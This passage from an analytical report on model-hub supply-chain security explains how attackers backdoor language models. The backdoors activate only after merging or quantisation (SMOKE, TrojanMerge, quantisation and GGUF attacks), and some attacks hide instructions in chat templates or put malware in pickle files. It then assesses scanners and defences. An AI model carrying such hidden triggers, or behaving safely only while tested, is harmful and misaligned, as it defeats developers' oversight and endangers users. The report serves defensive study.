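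The attack worked with all four merging methods tested, although the results for DARE depended heavily on the settings. When DARE dropped 80% of the weight changes, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers fell to 14.2%, while Mistral's stayed above 63% at every setting. TIES offered less protection. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 56.0% of prompts even when TIES kept only the largest 10% of changes, and to 88.1% when it kept 50%.

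*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a similar attack using LoRA adapters that are harmless alone but make a model comply with harmful requests when merged, again without a trigger. Splitting the attack across two or three adapters gave the best balance between strength and ease of distribution. Putting the whole attack into one adapter failed because that adapter was harmful by itself.

### One altered parent

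In a preprint from October 2026, Chen and colleagues described SMOKE, an attack that needs only one malicious parent model. That model refuses harmful requests whether or not they contain the trigger. After someone merges it with ordinary models from the same base, the merged model complies with harmful requests that contain the trigger.

SMOKE is based on treating every possible setting of a model's weights as a point on a map. In one region, the model refuses harmful requests even when they contain the trigger, and outside that region it complies. The attacker places the parent model just inside the border. Merging adds the other parents' changes to its weights, which can move the model over the border.

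Chen and colleagues prove that such a position exists if at least one possible merge would push a model outward from some point on the border. They also prove the fairly obvious point that the parent must be no further from the border than the merge can move it. The proof is sound but doesn't show that one parent would work with many different partners.

In the one-weight model, a parent at 0.55 is just inside the safe region. Averaging it with a partner at −1 gives −0.225, which is unsafe, but averaging it with a partner at +1 gives 0.775, which is safer than before. An attacker who doesn't know the partner can't tell whether the merge will make the model unsafe or safer.

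SMOKE trains the parent model by repeatedly simulating a merge, searching for changes that would suppress the backdoor, and adjusting the parent so that the backdoor appears anyway. The parent must also keep refusing when used alone. The search was essential, because without it the trigger worked at most 12.5% of the time after merging on Llama-3.1-8B.

A second proof limits how much worse the backdoor can perform when the model is merged with partners not used in training. It assumes that merging causes only shifts of limited size and simple structure, like those from LoRA. Chen and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the experiments are better evidence that the attack works with unfamiliar partners.

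Chen and colleagues altered one version each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. The altered models refused all 120 harmful requests in the test, with and without the trigger. They then merged each altered model with one or two unmodified models, such as a coding model and a multilingual model. With the trigger, the merged models complied with 85.8% to 95.8% of the requests, depending on the base model and merging method. Without it, the merged Qwen models still refused every request.

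Chen and colleagues also adapted Merge Hijacking, an attack whose backdoor already works in the parent, and tried to hide it with extra safety training. The training didn't hide the backdoor, since the trigger still worked on nearly half the requests in the Llama parent. The attack also failed after merging, as no merged model complied with more than 47% of requests.

Training an altered parent took between 52 and 100 minutes on four powerful graphics processors, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

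### How strong is the evidence for SMOKE?

A test with 120 requests can distinguish 0% compliance from 90%, but it can't establish that the parent never complies with a harmful request. A model that complied with 2.5% of harmful requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 120. The training and test requests also came from the same collection, AdvBench, so Chen and colleagues tested merged Llama models on two others, where the trigger worked between 94% and 99% of the time.

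The main results use a keyword measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no typical refusal phrases. Some of those answers may be useless or harmless. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the answers were harmful, the success rates fell to between 71.7% and 85.8%. These rates are still high, and they are better estimates of what an attacker could achieve.

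One Gemma model merged with TIES complied with only 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger according to the keyword measure, but GPT-5.4, the stricter judge, rated 33.3% of its answers harmful. The model may have opened some answers with a disclaimer that the keyword measure counted as a refusal. A careful tester would have found this merged model unsafe even without knowing about the trigger.

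The malicious parent's share of the merge also affects whether the attack works. The main tests used a merging coefficient of 1.0, which adds the parent's changes at full strength. Chen and colleagues also tried simple averaging, where each parent's share shrinks as the number of parents grows. Under averaging, the trigger in this version of SMOKE worked 91.7% of the time with two parents and 87.5% with three, but only 16.7% with four and never with six or seven.

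Adding many models at full strength had the opposite effect. With seven parents and a coefficient of 1.0, the merged model complied with 92.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger, although each parent alone had complied with fewer than 5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the parents' safety training interfered with one another. They don't report a comparable merge without the malicious parent, so that parent's role in the failure is unclear.

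The requirement for a common base is a smaller limitation, because people usually merge models that share one. An attacker only has to choose a popular base.

The altered parent was less capable than an ordinary model. The Llama version scored 60.1% on a programming test, compared with 69.4% for the base model, and lost 7 points on a multilingual knowledge test. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker could advertise it as a safety specialist, a model that people add to a merge so that the merged model refuses more reliably. It scored 100% on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 71.3% for the base model.

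The altered parent could make a merged model look safer or less safe, depending on the test a developer uses. When Chen and colleagues added it to a merge of a coding model and a multilingual model, the merged model's HarmBench score rose from 73.8% to 83.3%, which would give a developer reason to think the merge had become safer. On AdvBench, however, merged Llama models with the altered parent complied with between 8% and 18% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for ordinary merges.

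Chen and colleagues assume that the hub checks models for backdoors before releasing them. Hugging Face's scans don't test behaviour this way, so an attacker mainly needs to fool the people who choose the parent model for a merge. Chen and colleagues tried two backdoor detectors, which missed the altered parents but worked much better on the merged models.

### Rounding can also activate harmful behaviour

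Quantisation alone also made the altered Llama parent harmful. When Chen and colleagues quantised it to eight bits per weight, it complied with 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91.7% with it. SMOKE's training simulates merges, not quantisation, but rounding also moves the weights slightly, which can apparently push a model across the border of the safe region when it is already so close. Because this failure doesn't need the trigger, it is easy to find, but only by testing the quantised version.

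*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can build a language model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantisation. The attack works because quantisation rounds many different weights to the same value.

In the earlier rounding example, with permitted values 0.1 apart, every weight between 1.05 and 1.15 becomes 1.1. The attacker trains a harmful model in which one weight is 1.06. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well but lets this weight move only between 1.05 and 1.15, with a similar limit on every other weight that quantisation will round. If the weight ends up at 1.14, it still rounds to 1.1. Many small changes like this can make the full-precision model safe, but quantisation removes them and produces exactly the same quantised model as before the retraining.

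Quantisation is much easier for an attacker to exploit than merging, because the rounding rules are in public software while the weights of a merge partner are unknown. If the user chooses a method the attacker planned for, the harmful version will certainly appear. The attacker can also prepare for several methods at once by keeping each weight within the limits for all of them. The remaining uncertainty is whether those limits leave enough room to make the full-precision model behave well.

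Egashira and colleagues found that a model can often pass its tests and then turn harmful after quantisation. In one experiment, they trained three sizes of StarCoder, a family of coding models, and Microsoft's small general model Phi-2 so that the models would write insecure code once quantised. The table gives the share of code completions without security flaws. Its last column covers three common quantisation methods, one using eight bits per weight and two using four.

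| Model | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5–26.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7–19.3% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |

At full precision, three of the four altered models wrote safer code than the originals. A user who compared them before downloading would therefore have had a reason to choose the malicious version.

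Other abilities changed less. On the programming test HumanEval, Phi-2 scored 51.3% before the attack and 48.7% after it at full precision. The quantised versions of the attacked model scored between 41.5% and 43.6%. Some of that loss may come from ordinary rounding, but the comparison doesn't include a quantised version of the original model, so it can't show how much.

The security rate of 2.8% in the code tests means that the attacker could reliably produce the chosen flaws. It doesn't mean that 97% of all the model's code would be insecure, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same four kinds of Python vulnerability.

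Egashira and colleagues also used the method to make models refuse harmless requests and insert chosen content, such as a mention of McDonald's, into their answers. Quantisation activates all of these attacks without a trigger in the user's prompt, so they can affect everyone who runs the quantised model.

### Attacks on GGUF

The 2024 attack worked only on simple quantisation methods with fixed rounding rules. Many GGUF models instead use k-quants, a group of methods that adapt the permitted values to each small block of weights to minimise rounding error. Changing one weight may also change the permitted values for its neighbours, so the attacker can no longer calculate exact limits for each weight.

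In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues allowed most weights to move only towards the values that would replace them after rounding. These approximate limits do not guarantee that every weight rounds to the same value as before, but most did, and the harmful behaviour survived.

"Mind the Gap: A Practical Attack on GGUF Quantization" tested its attack on three language models and nine k-quant formats, which use roughly two to six bits per weight. The quantised models produced insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision models, and inserted the attacker's chosen content 85.0 points more often. The attack was less effective at making models refuse harmless requests, where the difference was 30.1 points. A single altered model could target all nine formats at once.

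These results matter for public hubs because k-quants are widely used. Egashira and colleagues counted more than 70,000 shared k-quant models on Hugging Face and over 100 million downloads through popular software. They conclude that using a complicated quantisation method is not a sufficient defence.

Creating a k-quant file takes more computing power than simple rounding, so volunteers often do it once and upload the result for others. An attacker could publish only the well-behaved full-precision model and wait for a volunteer to convert it. The volunteer would then unknowingly distribute the harmful version, and might have a better reputation than the attacker. A conversion service working as intended would produce the same harmful file, so the attacker would not need to hijack one.

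*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) again targets simple eight-bit and four-bit quantisation methods, using a new way to train harmful behaviour into a model and then hide it at full precision. Chen and colleagues also cite attacks that activate when a user fine-tunes a model or prunes it (removes some of its weights to save memory).

One possible defence, examined by Egashira and colleagues in their 2024 paper, is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. The 2024 attack depends on each weight staying within narrow limits, and noise can push some weights outside those limits. But the noise also alters models that haven't been tampered with, so anyone who uses this defence has to find an amount that disrupts the attack without making the model noticeably worse.

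## What do file scanners and repository monitoring catch?

File scanners look for code that would run when someone loads a model. They catch much of the known malware but can't find a backdoor in the weights. Repository monitoring tracks which files changed, when, and under what name. It can flag a suspicious change but usually can't show whether the change did harm.

### How a pickle scanner works

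A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them, list the functions the file would import, and compare them with a list of dangerous functions or a list of permitted ones.

According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub scans each pickle file, lists the functions it imports, and highlights suspicious ones, such as those that can run system commands. The company warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

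PickleScan, an open-source program that Hugging Face uses and helps develop, checks files against a list of dangerous functions. It misses any harmful function not on the list, and Python and its libraries contain thousands of functions, some of which can run commands indirectly. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs criticised such lists for this reason after finding two malicious models on the hub.

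A scanner that permits only listed functions has the opposite weakness, because it flags any function not on its list, including harmless ones from a new library. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes such a scanner, which caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones in its makers' own test. The makers created the malicious files by adding harmful code to clean models, so the test doesn't show how well the scanner detects a real attacker's file.

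Both approaches judge a function mainly by its name, although the same function can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the file tells it to do. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compared several scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. PickleScan and the similar ModelScan flagged the same 16 harmless models. ModelScan did so because it classes as dangerous a common Python function that looks up part of an object. PickleBall, which builds a separate list of permitted functions for each software library, blocked all 84 malicious models but also rejected 51 harmless ones.

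### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository whenever someone changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. One of its scanners is ClamAV, a free antivirus program that originally looked only for ordinary malware. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, says an updated version now scans every public file on the hub and can detect dangerous code in common pickle-based formats.

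The hub also shows scan results from other companies. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company's scanner, Guardian, has examined four million models since October 2024. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would appear beside files on the hub, with links to its full reports.

JFrog's scanner is designed to reduce false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that some harmless models contain code, so the scanner examines what the code would do instead of flagging all of it. JFrog claims that this removes 96% of the false alarms from the hub's other scanners. The company also found 25 malicious models that the others had missed, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Both figures come from a company selling security products, but the 25 models at least suggest that one scanner can catch what another misses.

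### What a warning does

If a scanner finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face shows a warning on the repository's page and advises the owner to remove the file. The warning doesn't stop people from downloading and loading the file, as Checkmarx's *The Hidden Supply Chain Risks in Open-Source AI Models* confirms. In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation still described only a warning.

Many users never see the warning, because their software downloads models without opening the web page. In an older analysis, Protect AI found that loading a flagged model from a program produced no warning. It also found that Hugging Face applied its warning banners inconsistently.

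According to Hugging Face, a scan can take a few minutes, and a file with neither a clean nor an infected badge may still be waiting for its scan or may have had a scan that failed. Someone who downloads a model immediately after a change could therefore receive a file that no scanner has checked.

Companies can set stricter rules for their own staff. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes a download service that rejects any model Hugging Face's scan has not marked as safe. This rule also blocks files still waiting to be scanned, but it can't stop a malicious file that the scan has wrongly marked as safe.

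### What studies have found

Early evidence showed large gaps in scanner coverage. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. It classed 59% of the model files (13,466 of 22,834) as being in unsafe formats. Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of those files, mainly because its scanner was limited to pickle and related formats.

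Files in unsafe formats can carry code, but most hold only a model, so this doesn't mean the scanner missed 62% of malware. The study also defined "unsafe" broadly, including two formats for which its own demonstration attack required the victim to extract the hidden code and run it.

The researchers also looked for malware directly by loading 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recording what each one did. Their program flagged 86 models, and manual checks confirmed 14 as malicious. Nine of these connected to an outside computer and gave it control of a command line. The other five opened a web browser, listed files or printed a message, so they were probably tests or pranks.

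Ali and Case ran a newer and much larger search with their own program, ModelShield, which loads and runs each model and watches for harmful activity. They checked 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. The table shows how other scanners did on those 41 models and on the earlier test set.

| Scanner | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models flagged, of 252 | Share of the 41 caught |
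|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 100% |

PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious models in the test set but only 56% of those on the hub. The gap may exist because attackers can run PickleScan on their own files and change them until it reports nothing. Scanner developers could also have learned from the test set, which was already public.

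ModelShield's 100% covers only the 41 models it found, so it leaves out any it missed. On the test set it missed 37 of 84, although 23 of those 37 did nothing harmful when loaded, including 16 that only printed text.

Fickling's result on the test set differs greatly from the one its makers reported. Ali and Case say it could not read PyTorch's archive formats, yet it caught 80% of the malicious models from the hub. The scanner's setup may have mattered as much as its list of permitted functions.

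These tests show that scanners can fail in three general ways. A scanner may not recognise a harmful function, may be unable to open a file that PyTorch can open, or may not support the file's format. Updating the list of dangerous functions fixes only the first of these.

### Why most alarms can be false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 repositories, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner detects 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

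- It flags 90 of the 100 malicious repositories.
- It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.
- Of the 10,089 flagged repositories, fewer than 1 in 100 are malicious.

Catching all 100 malicious repositories would hardly change the proportion of alarms that are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it much more, because there would be only about 100 false alarms alongside the 90 real ones.

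The true number of malicious models is unknown. At Ali and Case's rate of 41 in 105,000, or about 390 per million, about 3% of the alarms in this example would be real. In the 2024 study by Casey and colleagues, 14 of 86 alarms (16%) were real. Malicious models were more common in that sample, at about 1 in 900, and the false alarm rate was lower, at about 0.6%.

This helps explain why a hub might warn users instead of blocking every flagged file. In the worked example, automatic blocking would remove 111 harmless repositories for each malicious one. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model for rating software vulnerabilities complained about one likely false alarm. Warning users has a drawback too, because frequent false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, including the real ones.

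A scanner's alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to inspect the file more closely, either by hand or by running it in an isolated environment, as Casey and colleagues did. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, so running it on 10,089 flagged repositories would take one machine about a day and a half if each held one model.

### A false Qwen2 model

In March 2026, an attacker uploaded a repository presented as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository contained no working model. Its only weight file was a pickle with code that would connect to the attacker's server and give the attacker a command line on the victim's computer.

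The repository stayed on the hub for three days and showed 108 downloads. When researchers found it on 30 March, every scanner on its page either reported no issue or still had the file queued. The harmful command was in plain text, but according to the researchers, PyTorch could read the file's packaging and the scanners could not. Hugging Face removed the repository after the researchers reported it.

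This is strong evidence that several scanners can fail together, because they checked the same file and missed the problem, apparently for the same reason. It is weaker evidence of harm, because some of the 108 downloads may have been automated, the researchers identified no victim, and PyTorch's restricted loading mode should have rejected the file.

A simple comparison of the weight file's size with the configuration file would have exposed the fake. The configuration described a 24-layer network, which the researchers estimated would need about 300 megabytes of weights. The weight file was 10.2 kilobytes, roughly 30,000 times too small.

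### A false privacy filter

A malicious repository in May 2026 reached far more people, judging by its download count. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added instructions to run a script from the repository.

On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer's report.

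The number of victims was probably far lower than the download count. HiddenLayer thought the download and like counts were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that looked automatically generated. People who did download the files were safe unless they ran the script. Still, the inflated counts made the repository more visible and probably more convincing.

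HiddenLayer linked the attack to six earlier repositories under another account, all containing a nearly identical script. Five had "GGUF" in their names, as if they were ordinary conversions, and one of those also had "Merged". Here an attacker used the appearance of merged and converted models to spread malware, but didn't need to merge or convert anything because the harmful code was in the script.

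### Code and settings beside the weights

The privacy filter case shows why checking only weight files isn't enough. Some repositories contain Python scripts that define an unusual network or prepare its input. If the user allows it, the Transformers library can download and run these scripts when loading the model.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code that could run when a model loads in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. They ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories they had collected, and none of the four reported anything in this code. That is weak evidence that the code was safe, because these tools mainly examine model files.

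Source code scanners did find weaknesses. One of them, Bandit, flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories. Most of its findings were minor programming faults, not signs of malware.

Asking users before running a script gives them some protection, but the software should also ask before saving the script to their computer. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library, which saved Python files from a repository to the user's computer before checking whether the user had agreed. This is less dangerous than running the files without permission.

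Other files can change a model's behaviour without running an attacker's program. A chat template formats a conversation for the model and marks which parts come from the user. An attacker could edit the template to add a hidden instruction to every conversation. Comparing weight files would not reveal the change, because the weights would be unchanged.

A tokenizer file maps pieces of text to numbers, and the tokenizer uses it to turn the model's numerical output back into text. If someone changed an entry, the same output could appear as different text. A tokenizer may have more than 100,000 entries, so comparing it with the original by computer is much more practical than reading it line by line, as a reviewer can do with a short template.

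GGUF stores the tokenizer and usually the chat template in the same file as the weights, so a converter could alter them without leaving a separate file for anyone to notice. GGUF metadata can also be a route for malicious code if the program reading it has a flaw. The scanner from Socket, a security company, looks for such attacks.

### Why a clean scan says nothing about behaviour

A pickle scanner lists the functions a file calls and ignores the weights. Training a backdoor into a model changes the weights but leaves the function calls the same. The malicious parent models in the laboratory attacks on merging could therefore get past even a perfect pickle scanner.

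A clean result for a Safetensors file is even less informative, because the scanner has no instructions to inspect.

Running the model in an isolated environment reveals only some kinds of harm. ModelShield records requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. A chat model that gives a harmful answer makes much the same requests as one that refuses, so these records don't distinguish the two. Finding this kind of harm requires testing the model's answers or studying its weights.

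### What to watch in a repository

A repository's owner can check its history to see when someone replaced a weight file. New weights for a model finished months ago deserve an explanation, especially if nobody has updated the model card. The history doesn't show whether the new weights improve the model, fix an error or add a backdoor.

The pattern of changes can also be a clue. The fake Qwen2 repository had 12 changes from one person in two days, 11 of them with the same automatic message. The researchers thought the attacker was repeatedly adjusting the harmful code. But honest users also upload several versions in a row, so the impossible file size was a much better warning sign.

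Deceptive look-alike names are hard to detect on a model hub. In ordinary software, a package name one or two characters away from a popular one is suspicious. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that small differences between model names are normal and might indicate a different size or version. It concluded that ordinary look-alike detection would miss some attacks that exploit this naming habit.

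People usually name merges and conversions after the original model, which makes malicious uploads harder to recognize. A GGUF file with "Qwen" in its name, uploaded from an unfamiliar account, may be a volunteer's legitimate conversion or a malicious file. The account name is therefore more informative than the model name, and users can check whether the original developer links to that account.

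When an attacker uses a stolen access token, the changes appear under the real owner's name. The owner might notice changes made at an unusual hour, to many repositories at once, or through a service they no longer use. Hugging Face lets people sign their changes with a cryptographic key, but it notes that a signature confirms where a file came from and does not guarantee that the file is safe.

### The SF_Convertbot Scanner

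OWASP recommends strict monitoring of places where people develop models together, and gives the SF_Convertbot Scanner as an example of a suitable tool. Ross (2024) wrote this short script after HiddenLayer showed that attackers could abuse the Safetensors conversion bot. Despite its name, the script does not scan the contents of model files.

The script takes the name of a Hugging Face account, lists all the models the account has published, goes through their pull requests, and reports any that came from SFconvertbot. Model owners can use it to check their own repositories, and other people can check accounts whose models they use.

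A match shows only that the bot proposed a change, which it has done tens of thousands of times. If an attacker had stolen the bot's token, the attacker's pull requests would appear under the bot's name, and the script would not distinguish them from the ordinary ones.

If the script finds no match, that is only slightly reassuring. It misses the conversion service's pull requests from before March 2023, which don't carry the bot's name. It would also miss a tampered file that someone uploaded directly or that came from a merging Space or another conversion service.

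The script is useful for listing files to check, particularly for an organisation with hundreds of models. It can't stop a pull request, and it finds one only when somebody runs it, so it does less than OWASP suggests in presenting such tools as a way to "prevent and quickly detect any abuse". When the script finds a pull request, the owner still has to check whether the converted file contains the same weights as the original.

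## What do tests of weights and behaviour catch?

A short safety test can expose a merged model that gives harmful answers to everyone. A backdoor is much harder to find before release, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. People can test each parent before merging, build a defence into the merge, or test the merged model before and during use.

### Before the merge

Testing the parent models catches some attacks. Three of TrojanMerge's six altered parents were noticeably more harmful than the originals. But SMOKE's altered parents refused every harmful request in the test, even with the trigger, so they would have passed the same kind of test.

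A parent model with a working backdoor can also pass, because a tester would have to guess the trigger, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out. If the tokenizer has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

Researchers therefore also look for signs of a backdoor in the weights. A hub seldom has the trigger or a clean copy of the model, so it would need a detector that works without either. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner meant to do this. In an early test on eight models, it rated none of them clean and marked all five clean ones as suspicious, so the test can't show whether a clean rating would be reliable. The test was also made easier because some of the backdoored models came with a clean version for comparison.

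*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for an internal mechanism shared by backdoors with different triggers and effects. A detector based on such a mechanism could find unfamiliar backdoors. However, the paper studies backdoors that already respond to their triggers. A parent model like SMOKE's, whose trigger does nothing until after a merge, may be harder to detect.

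It takes less work to change the parent slightly and test it again. Quantisation alone made SMOKE's Llama parent harmful, so benchmarking the quantised copy would have exposed it. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned this parent briefly on 1,000 ordinary instructions, but it still complied with under 1% of harmful requests, so not every change reveals the problem.

### During the merge

Whoever performs the merge has all the parents' weights and can discard suspicious changes. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, assume that this person has unlabelled example images but doesn't know which parents have backdoors or what the triggers look like. Their method has four main steps:

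1. For each task, calculate a small change to the images that imitates the effect of a trigger.
2. Find the weights that are most sensitive to this change, since they may belong to a backdoor.
3. Find the weights where the parents' tasks interfere with each other.
4. Reset both groups of weights to their values in the base model and merge the rest.

The method modestly lowered attack success rates, by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with existing merging methods, and reduced normal accuracy by about 1%. In one test that merged two backdoored models with four clean ones using a leading merging method, the attack succeeded over 35% of the time on average across all six tasks. Even a ten-point reduction would leave the attack working on about a quarter of triggered images. Yang and colleagues ran these tests on CLIP image classifiers, so the results may not apply to language models.

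*Backdoor Vectors* proposes a simpler defence based on subtraction. A backdoor vector is a backdoored model's weights minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. If a weight is 1.4 in the backdoored model and 1.3 in the clean one, the vector's entry for that weight is 0.1. Adding the vector to a clean model creates the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model weakens the backdoor.

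A defender doesn't have a clean version of the attacker's model, so they train a substitute model with a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square. They then calculate the substitute's backdoor vector and subtract it from the merged model. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target or training data.

Subtracting a substitute backdoor's weight changes helps only if different backdoors change the weights in similar directions. On three image datasets, the weight changes from a simple attack and from BadMerging had a cosine similarity of 0.50 to 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Because the match is partial, subtraction will probably leave some of the backdoor and remove some useful changes.

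*Backdoor Vectors* describes the defence as effective even against an unknown backdoor. But Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Parameters to Feature Space* that subtraction often fails to remove backdoors without substantially reducing normal performance, because the backdoor's weights are hard to separate from the useful ones.

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative in which the defender trains an extra "anti-backdoor" model and merges it with the suspect merged model. If the extra model's share is 0.3, the result keeps 70% of the original merge's changes to the base model. The defender needs example data and another training run, and giving the extra model too large a share could weaken the skills inherited from the parent models. Zhu and colleagues report strong protection with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

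Attackers can also use backdoor vectors. *Backdoor Vectors* combined several of them, keeping only the weight changes that agreed in sign, and produced a backdoor with a simple trigger that survived merging.

None of these defences identifies which parent introduced the problem. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which proposes a defence for merged image generators, notes the same gap in existing defences for them.

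### Safety-aware merging

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues proposed safety-aware merging for language models, which treats refusing harmful requests as another skill to preserve. It adds safety examples to the data used to choose the merging coefficients. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes two limitations of this kind of defence: it measures safety with fixed prompts, and it requires a new optimisation for every merge.

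*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* tested safety-aware merging on parents altered with TrojanMerge. The method gave nearly all the weight to one parent, which the paper presents as a failure of the defence. The user doesn't get a model with both parents' skills, but such a merge should be far safer than a balanced one.

If the weight on the second parent is very close to zero, this outcome is better described as avoiding the merge. Even with a 90% to 10% split, the altered Mistral merge gave harmful responses to nearly half the prompts. The researchers don't report the harmful response rate of their safety-aware merges, so the remaining risk is unclear. The chosen parent could also be unsafe by itself, since both altered Llama 2 models answered more than a quarter of harmful prompts.

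A merging tool could warn the user when it finds no safe, balanced merge. It probably couldn't give this warning about SMOKE. The merged Qwen models refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, so the safety examples would have revealed no problem.

The merging method can also affect how well a defence works. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers to preserve a fine-tuned model's safety training. Linear merging and DARE gave similar results. TIES improved safety in one Llama 2 experiment, but in the others it lowered performance and sometimes made the model more harmful.

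### Before release

An ordinary safety benchmark would easily catch TrojanMerge's merged models, so the attack depends on nobody testing them. Even the least harmful model would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing five randomly chosen prompts.

The same benchmark, HarmBench, would not reliably catch SMOKE. Without the trigger, merged Llama models complied with about 30% of its requests. An ordinary merge of a coding model and a multilingual model failed about 26% of the benchmark, though under a different scoring method. A developer who expected ordinary merges to score this badly might see nothing unusual.

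In red teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave and adapt their prompts to its answers. This can reveal weaknesses that a benchmark's fixed list of prompts misses, but testers still have to guess a trigger. A nearly correct guess may produce an ordinary refusal, which gives them no clue that they were close.

### During use

BEAT, a detector that Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, designed for backdoored chat models, waits for someone to supply the trigger. It checks each input as it arrives and doesn't need access to the weights. The operator first chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. BEAT then works as follows:

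1. Send the probe to the model ten times and record the first few words of each answer.
2. Add the user's input after the probe and record ten more answers.
3. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ in meaning.
4. Flag the input if the difference is above a chosen threshold.

The model usually keeps refusing the probe when the added input is an ordinary question or another harmful request. A trigger turns off the refusals, so the model starts answering the probe as well. BEAT checks for this change, so the operator doesn't have to predict which harmful answer the attacker wants. The operator can reuse the model's answers to the probe alone, so each new input requires only the answers to the probe with that input added.

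Yi and colleagues report BEAT's results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean inputs score 0.5 and 0.1, the triggered input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

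In the BEAT paper's tests on several language models, the method's average AUROC was 99.6%. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, it caught every triggered input. A service with a million clean requests a day would get 50,000 false alarms at that threshold, so it would need a stricter one. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a phrase, the AUROC fell to 93.7%, or 96.5% with three probes.

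Chen and colleagues used BEAT on SMOKE. The table shows its AUROC on the unaltered base models, the altered parents and the merged models.

| Model | Unaltered base | Altered parent | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.2% | 50.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9% | 57.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.6% | 51.1% | 100% |

BEAT's low scores on the altered parents are reasonable, because the trigger has no effect on those models. Developers therefore need to test the merged model, even if someone has carefully tested its parents. The base models' results also show that a moderately high AUROC doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Adding the trigger phrase may have slightly changed these unaltered models' answers.

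Chen and colleagues could calculate these scores because they knew the trigger and had added it to 100 of their 200 harmful test requests. Someone reviewing a model before release has no triggered inputs, so BEAT would have nothing to detect. It can protect a service in use, but days without an alarm may only mean that nobody has sent the trigger yet.

BEAT also depends on the model refusing the probe when no trigger is present. Chen and colleagues adapted Merge Hijacking to make models comply with harmful requests, and the resulting parents complied with about 60% of such requests even without the trigger. BEAT's AUROC on these parents was only 33% to 39%. An ordinary benchmark would easily detect such a model, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

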